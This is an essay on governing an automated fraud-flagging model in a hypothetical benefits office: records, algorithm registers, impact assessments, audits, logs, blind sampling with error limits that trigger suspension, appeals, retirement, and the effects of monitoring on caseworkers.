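Dividing the duties in the benefits office helps only if the people who hold them find out when something goes wrong. Someone has to count the model's mistakes so that the system owner can suspend it if it makes too many, and record who chose the threshold so that the director can justify it to a tribunal.

### Records of the whole process

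*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes that an organisation keep records of every stage of a decision so that others can assess it. This approach, called reviewability, draws on English administrative law. A judge reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and relied on accurate facts, rather than whether the result was right. She can ask the same about a learned model without understanding its weights. For the benefits model, she would want to know who chose address changes as an input, what data the engineers used, and what the caseworker did with the score.

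Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. The examples in the last column apply them to the benefits office.

| Stage | Steps | Records in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying the system | Why managers decided to look for wrong claims, which alternatives they rejected, and the contract |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Who wrote the notes on past claims, why address changes became an input, and error rates by group |
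| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The model version, the score, the documents the caseworker opened, his reason, and the date the payment stopped |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the system, what they found, and what the office changed |

At each step, the office works out who may have to answer to whom, and keeps the records that the forum, the body owed the answer, would need. A tribunal hearing one appeal needs the caseworker's reasons, while an auditor needs results from thousands of claims. Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant to the forum, accurate and complete, proportionate, and comprehensible to their readers. A record of every mouse click would be neither proportionate nor comprehensible, because nobody could find the important entries.

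The records must also cover what people actually do, since daily practice often differs from the manual. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that arise because staff never thought to write a choice down. They also accept that records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them, so every control needs a person who must respond to the record as well as one who writes it.

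### An inventory with a named owner

The first record is a list of every system that affects decisions about people, with its purpose, supplier, version, status and owner. The director refuses to pay for any system that isn't listed. The list should include simple formulas. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes a concern that registers based on the AI Act's definition of AI would leave out rule-based systems. Robodebt's averaging was such a system.

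Many governments publish such lists as registers, so we can see how they fail. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, but only two had fields for risks, two for the legal basis and two for outside evaluation. The US inventory had fields for 21 of the 23 kinds of information they looked for, but agencies had filled in only 55% of it on average. Argentina's entries were complete but had only five fields.

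Systems missing from a register are harder to spot than empty fields in it. The Dutch national register held 1,507 records and a European database had 168 for the Netherlands, but Das and Guha could match only nine between the two. They will have missed some matches because names and descriptions vary, but an outsider still could not treat either source as a full list. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 systems in the Canadian federal register released in November 2025. They could not find Chinook, a well-known tool for processing visa applications, under that name. One entry covers a border agency tool that uses 28 banks of personal data and flags travellers, but the entry gives almost no information about how officers review the flags.

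The Dutch consumer and competition regulator describes certain algorithms only in broad terms to avoid undermining its supervision, according to NL Digital Government. The benefits office could likewise describe its fraud rules publicly in broad terms, as long as its internal list is complete.

Registers seem to do more good inside an organisation than outside it. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people who produce or use the Dutch registers. Watchdogs and oversight bodies did not find them useful, but she saw signs that registering a system could discipline the organisation. Peljto and colleagues explain that officials who complete an entry have to consider whether the system is justified and what its legal basis is. This helps only organisations that take part, and Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Peljto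 and colleagues also cite a proposal that organisations give a reason for every field they leave empty. This would take very little effort and would prevent officials from skipping the question about legal basis unnoticed.

### Impact assessment before the decision to buy

In an impact assessment, the office writes down whom the system could harm, how, and what the office will do about that harm. The director then decides whether to go ahead. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required this of federal departments since 2019. One version of the Canadian questionnaire had 51 questions about risks and 34 about ways to reduce them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

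The answers in the assessment place the system on one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards it needs. Safeguards such as human supervision don't lower the level. At every level, departments must test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before use. From level two upwards, they must also publish the assessment and a peer review before launch, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. A senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for completing and publishing the assessment, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

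Compliance looks weak. Das and colleagues found few completed assessments among the systems in the federal register, and they cite a count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published assessment. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because some of the tools may not have needed one. Publication is also uneven across departments, with nearly half of the published assessments concerning the immigration department, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

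The questions in an assessment can be poor. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) looked at a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. It criticises the yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, because they leave no room to elaborate, and finds little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. Officials who oversee the process told the World Privacy Forum that assessments improve when lawyers and subject specialists work on them alongside IT staff.

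Even imperfect assessments can be useful. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Canadian immigration lawyer who uses them to understand the systems that affect his clients. His example does not show whether assessed systems make fewer mistakes.

The benefits office could improve on the Canadian form by asking for numbers. Answering yes to "Will the system affect vulnerable people?" commits nobody to anything. It would be better to ask what share of confirmed flags can turn out to be wrong before the office stops using the model. If the director answers 25%, others can hold her to that limit.

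### Purchase terms

A contract with a supplier can make all the later controls impossible. In Australia, someone asked how software had calculated rental subsidies but could not get the information, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rules protected it. Cobbe and colleagues recommend that the buyer keep the tender documents, the specification and the acceptance tests, and ensure it can audit suppliers or compel them to provide information.

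The benefits office's contract should require the supplier to keep every version the office has used and to announce changes in advance. It should also let the office run its own tests, bring in an auditor of its choice, and take its scores and logs with it in a usable format when the contract ends. The purchasing team negotiates these rights, but they are useful only if the system owner uses them. The office won't have them if the model arrives as a free extra in software it already rents and nobody negotiates.

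The office also needs to know which model it has bought, or it will struggle to notice when the supplier replaces the model. Yorke (2026) notes in *Beyond accuracy* that the UK government's template for transparency records lets public bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products.

### Testing before use

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a five-stage audit that an organisation's own staff carry out before launch, while the organisation can still cancel the project.

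| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for, whom it could harm and how similar products have failed | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, and begin a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the engineers have documented the data and the model | Checklist, datasheet for the data, model card |
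| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the organisation's stated principles and recommend what to do | Plan for reducing risks, design history, final report |

The list of failures comes from aerospace engineering. For each part of the system, the team asks how it could go wrong, what would follow and how to prevent it. In the benefits office, the software might fail to read a photographed payslip. The model would then flag a correct claim, a hurried caseworker might confirm the flag, and the claimant could miss her rent. The auditors would therefore test the system with blurred and tilted photographs. The design history, which Raji and colleagues borrowed from the medical device industry, keeps the documents together so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

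Two invented products illustrate the audit procedure. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. It works badly for people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, but the company can add more varied training data, ask users' permission and go ahead. The other is a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where a missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could split up a family. The audit may lead the company to cancel this project.

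Raji and colleagues don't specify how close two groups' error rates must be, but suggest that organisations set tolerable limits in advance, as safety engineers do. They also concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, so an audit can turn into reputation management. The benefits office could reduce this risk by having the auditors report to the director instead of the system owner, and send their report to an outside audit office at the same time. The examples are hypothetical, so they don't prove that the procedure prevents harm. Internal audits have helped control risk in aviation and pharmaceuticals, but those industries also have strict regulators.

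Versions of an automated system can be almost equally accurate yet label many cases differently. In an experiment from April 2026, Yorke used GPT-4o, an older language model, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Eight versions of the setup differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. Their accuracy, measured against human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup.

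Yorke then kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed. This raised the default setup's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. A supplier could truthfully quote the higher figure and still mislead the office, so the auditors should ask which cases the supplier left out.

The experiment also tested a rule for sending uncertain answers to a human reviewer. With the same cut-off, the rule sent 0.9% of answers to a reviewer under one setup and 41.0% under another. Part of this difference may arise because, for some setups, Yorke took the confidence score from a point before the model had reached its final answer. But an office that buys "human review of uncertain cases" would face the same problem, and should find out how many cases would need review before it hires reviewers.

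Sorting parliamentary questions is a very different task from deciding benefit claims, so these percentages won't apply to the benefits model. Yorke's review of 37 British and EU policy documents is more relevant. Both the British and EU documents call for testing and oversight, but they leave much of the choice of measures and limits to the organisations.

### Logs

A log connects each decision to the model version, inputs, score, threshold and caseworker's reason. The system owner should read a sample of the entries every month, and a claimant who appeals should receive the entries about her case.

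Logs are easy to lose. Yorke tested 17 setups, but usable results survived for only eight because the cloud environment that held the raw outputs was deleted. Five months later, Yorke repeated the default setup under a model name that did not specify an exact version, so the effects of the setup could not be separated from changes in the model over time. A benefits office with the same gaps in its records could not tell a claimant which model had flagged her.

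People can tamper with records. *Accountability Capture* surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. One respondent described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets, then reversing them after the audit. An organisation can make this harder by keeping a log that accepts corrections only as new entries, each with a name and a time. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to each month's log, as Kroll and colleagues proposed for decision rules, would expose later edits.

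### Monitoring by group

A caseworker who corrects one flag cannot see whether the model is getting worse. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone follows results across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. In the benefits office, the system owner is responsible for systemic oversight.

The override rate is the easiest figure for her to collect. Caseworkers currently override 384 of 1,440 flags, or 27%. Suppose the rate drops to 5% next year, with the same number of flags. The model may have improved so much that only 72 flags are mistaken, and caseworkers catch them all. Or the model may be as bad as before, with 720 mistaken flags, while tired caseworkers release 72 of them and confirm the other 648. Of the 1,368 confirmed flags, none would be wrong in the first case and 47% would be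 wrong in the second. She can't tell which case she is in from the override rate alone.

The office can tell the two cases apart with a blind second review. Staff from another team use the original documents to judge a random sample of confirmed flags, without seeing the score or the first decision. The office mixes in released and unflagged claims so that the reviewers can't guess the answer just from receiving a file. In a sample of 200 confirmed flags, they would find no mistakes in the first case and about 95 in the second.

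At present, 1,056 flags stand after review, and 408 of them (39%) are wrong. The office doesn't know this, but a sample of 200 would turn up about 77 mistakes. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.386 × 0.614/200) ≈ 0.067

or about 7 percentage points, so the office could conclude that between 32% and 45% of its confirmed flags are wrong. At forty minutes a file, checking the sample takes 133 hours, compared with 960 hours for the caseworkers' own review. The extra files in the mix would add to this.

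The office can also use this sample to compare the groups. It would contain about 127 files from group A, 45 of them wrong (35%), and 73 from group B, 32 of them wrong (44%). With so few files, these shares are too close to prove a difference. But the office also needs to know how many people with correct claims lose their payments. It can estimate the number of correct claims in each group by randomly checking unflagged claims. With that estimate, it finds that someone in group B with a correct claim is about three times as likely to have it stopped as someone in group A, and at least twice as likely after allowing for chance.

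This kind of monitoring fails if the second team shares the first team's habits. If both treat a missing payslip as proof of a wrong claim, they will agree and both be mistaken. The office should therefore have someone phone the employer in a few of the sampled cases.

### Changes to the model

The supplier will retrain the model from time to time, and the office may move the threshold or redesign its form. The office records each change, who asked for it and who approved it. The system owner should be able to refuse a new version. Canadian departments have to update their published assessments after changes to a system's functions or scope, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.

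Approving a new version requires more than comparing totals, because individual results can change while the totals stay the same. Suppose the old and new models each flag 1,440 of last year's claims and are equally accurate. If 300 claims have lost their flag and another 300 have gained one, 600 results have changed. The system owner should have those 600 files examined group by group before the new version affects anyone's payment.

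Small changes are the most likely to go unchecked. An engineer may lower the threshold by two points after a phone call, or the supplier may update a component that reads scanned documents. A language model's results can change even when the settings stay the same. When Yorke ran the same setup five times, 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once. If the office used such a model to read payslips, it should process some payslips twice and send any with differing results to a person.

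### A limit that triggers suspension

In the impact assessment, the director agreed that no more than 25% of confirmed flags should be wrong. A fixed limit is useful because, once a system is running and saving money, managers can find reasons to tolerate whatever the latest figure is. The limit should depend on how much harm an error causes. Yorke found a British testing framework that gives more than 80% acceptable outputs as an example, but a badly labelled document and a stopped payment should not have the same limit.

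The sample will never give the exact error rate, so the office has to decide beforehand what to do when the result is unclear.

| Mistakes in a sample of 200 | What the office can conclude | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | The true share is very probably below 25% | Continue |
| 40 to 62 | The true share could be on either side of 25% | Check another 200 files within a month and keep paying flagged claimants meanwhile |
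| 63 or more | The true share is very probably above 25% | Suspend the model |

With 77 mistakes, the office has to suspend the model, but it need not wait a year to find out. If the second team checked 100 of the 264 flags confirmed in the first quarter, it would find about 39 mistakes, which would put the true share between 29% and 49%. The system owner could then suspend the model after about 102 wrongly stopped payments instead of 408. She should set the dates of these checks in advance, because checking the figures every week makes a false alarm more likely.

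If the office suspended the model and caseworkers checked 1,440 claims at random instead, they would find about 173 wrong ones, compared with 720 among the model's flags. This is a strong reason to begin with a partial suspension, in which the model still selects claims for checking but a flag no longer stops anyone's payment. If the model keeps flagging far more people from group B with correct claims, the office should switch it off completely.

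Stopping the model doesn't help the people it has already harmed. The second team has found 77 of the 408 wrongly stopped payments. About 331 more are among the other 856 confirmed flags, so the office must check those too, which would take 571 hours at forty minutes each. It should restore each payment as soon as it finds the error, without waiting for the claimant to appeal.

An office often can't suspend its model in practice because it has no other way to process claims. It should keep a manual procedure and rehearse it once a year. The system owner should be able to suspend the model without anyone else's approval, but restarting it should require the director's written approval and a new sample with 39 mistakes or fewer. Yorke points out that the AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend them under certain risk conditions. That duty is of limited use if the office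 isn't measuring its errors.

### Appeals that change the system

An appeal can reveal one mistake and often others like it. The office should record the reason for each reversal, the model version and, where the law allows, the claimant's group. If a tribunal finds that a claimant's employer never issued payslips, the system owner should look for every confirmed flag with the same cause and have those claims reopened. The department behind Robodebt instead accepted tribunal rulings in individual cases and left the scheme unchanged.

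Counting successful appeals is a bad way to measure errors. If one in ten of the 408 people with wrongly stopped payments appealed and won, the office would see 41 reversals out of 1,056 confirmed flags. It might report an error rate of 4% when the true rate was 39%. People who appeal also differ from those who don't. For instance, they may have an adviser. A supplier who retrained the model mainly on their cases could improve it only for people who appeal.

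Governments pay little attention to appeals in their registers. Das and Guha found that only the US inventory has a question about appeals, and that agencies often leave it blank.

### Retirement

When the office stops using the model, it records the date, the reason and the last version, and keeps whatever open appeals will require. The system owner then has to find out where the model's scores have been copied, because a risk label in another agency's database can affect someone for years after the model is retired. The next supplier might also train its model on notes that caseworkers wrote while influenced by the old one.

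Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) advise attending to register entries until the end of a system's life, but entries need attention afterwards too. Amsterdam's entry for its abandoned welfare model still omits the results of the pilot that ended it. In Das and Guha's comparison, only 6.5% of the records that gave a system's stage were for retired systems. Deleting an entry makes it harder for someone to challenge an old decision and for another city to avoid the same mistake. The office can delete personal files once the time for appeals has passed and keep anonymous totals by group for much longer.

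### Surveillance of staff

All these controls record in detail how caseworkers spend their day. *Accountability Capture* takes its title from the idea that an organisation has to rearrange work to make it recordable, and that people then adapt their work to what is recorded. If the log counts opened documents, caseworkers will learn to open documents without reading them.

Of the survey's 100 respondents, 47 said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some described colleagues as depressed or less focused. But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. The respondents came from an online research platform and had experience in software development. Caseworkers might well be less enthusiastic, so the survey is better evidence that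 these effects occur than of how common they are.

It is best to collect less data about caseworkers' behaviour and more about results. A blind second review shows whether flags are right, which matters more than how long a file stayed open. As with the planted test files, caseworkers can see their own results in private, while managers see only team figures. A caseworker who repeatedly confirms obvious mistakes will eventually have to be identified, but the rules for doing so should be written before logging begins, and staff representatives should help draft them.

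Records can protect caseworkers too. If the log shows that managers gave a caseworker ten minutes for a file that needed forty, they will find it hard to blame him for what he missed.

### Paperwork in place of judgement

Another complaint is that officials will complete the forms and stop thinking. Nieuwenhuizen partly agrees, and concludes that Dutch registers are currently "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations rather than a meaningful tool for transparency. Targets can encourage box-ticking. The Dutch interior ministry wants 1,600 published descriptions in 2026, according to NL Digital Government. It also wants better descriptions, but entries are easier to count than to judge, and an entry for an uncontroversial chatbot counts as much towards the target as one for a fraud model.

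Raji and colleagues suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk instead of letting them tick yes or no. That helps, but a fluent description can be as uninformative as a tick. A more reliable test is whether a document could change what someone does. The 25% limit passes this test because a bad sample forces the system owner to act, while a forty-page statement of values that no result could contradict fails it. After two years, the office should drop any form that has never affected a decision, unless a court or a claimant might need it.

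A system owner may come to rely on the limit instead of her own judgement. If she finds 39 mistakes in 200 files, she may feel permitted to carry on, although 39 people have lost money they were entitled to. The rule should therefore set only the point at which she must suspend the model, and leave her free to suspend it immediately for other reasons, such as discovering that five of the 39 were evicted.
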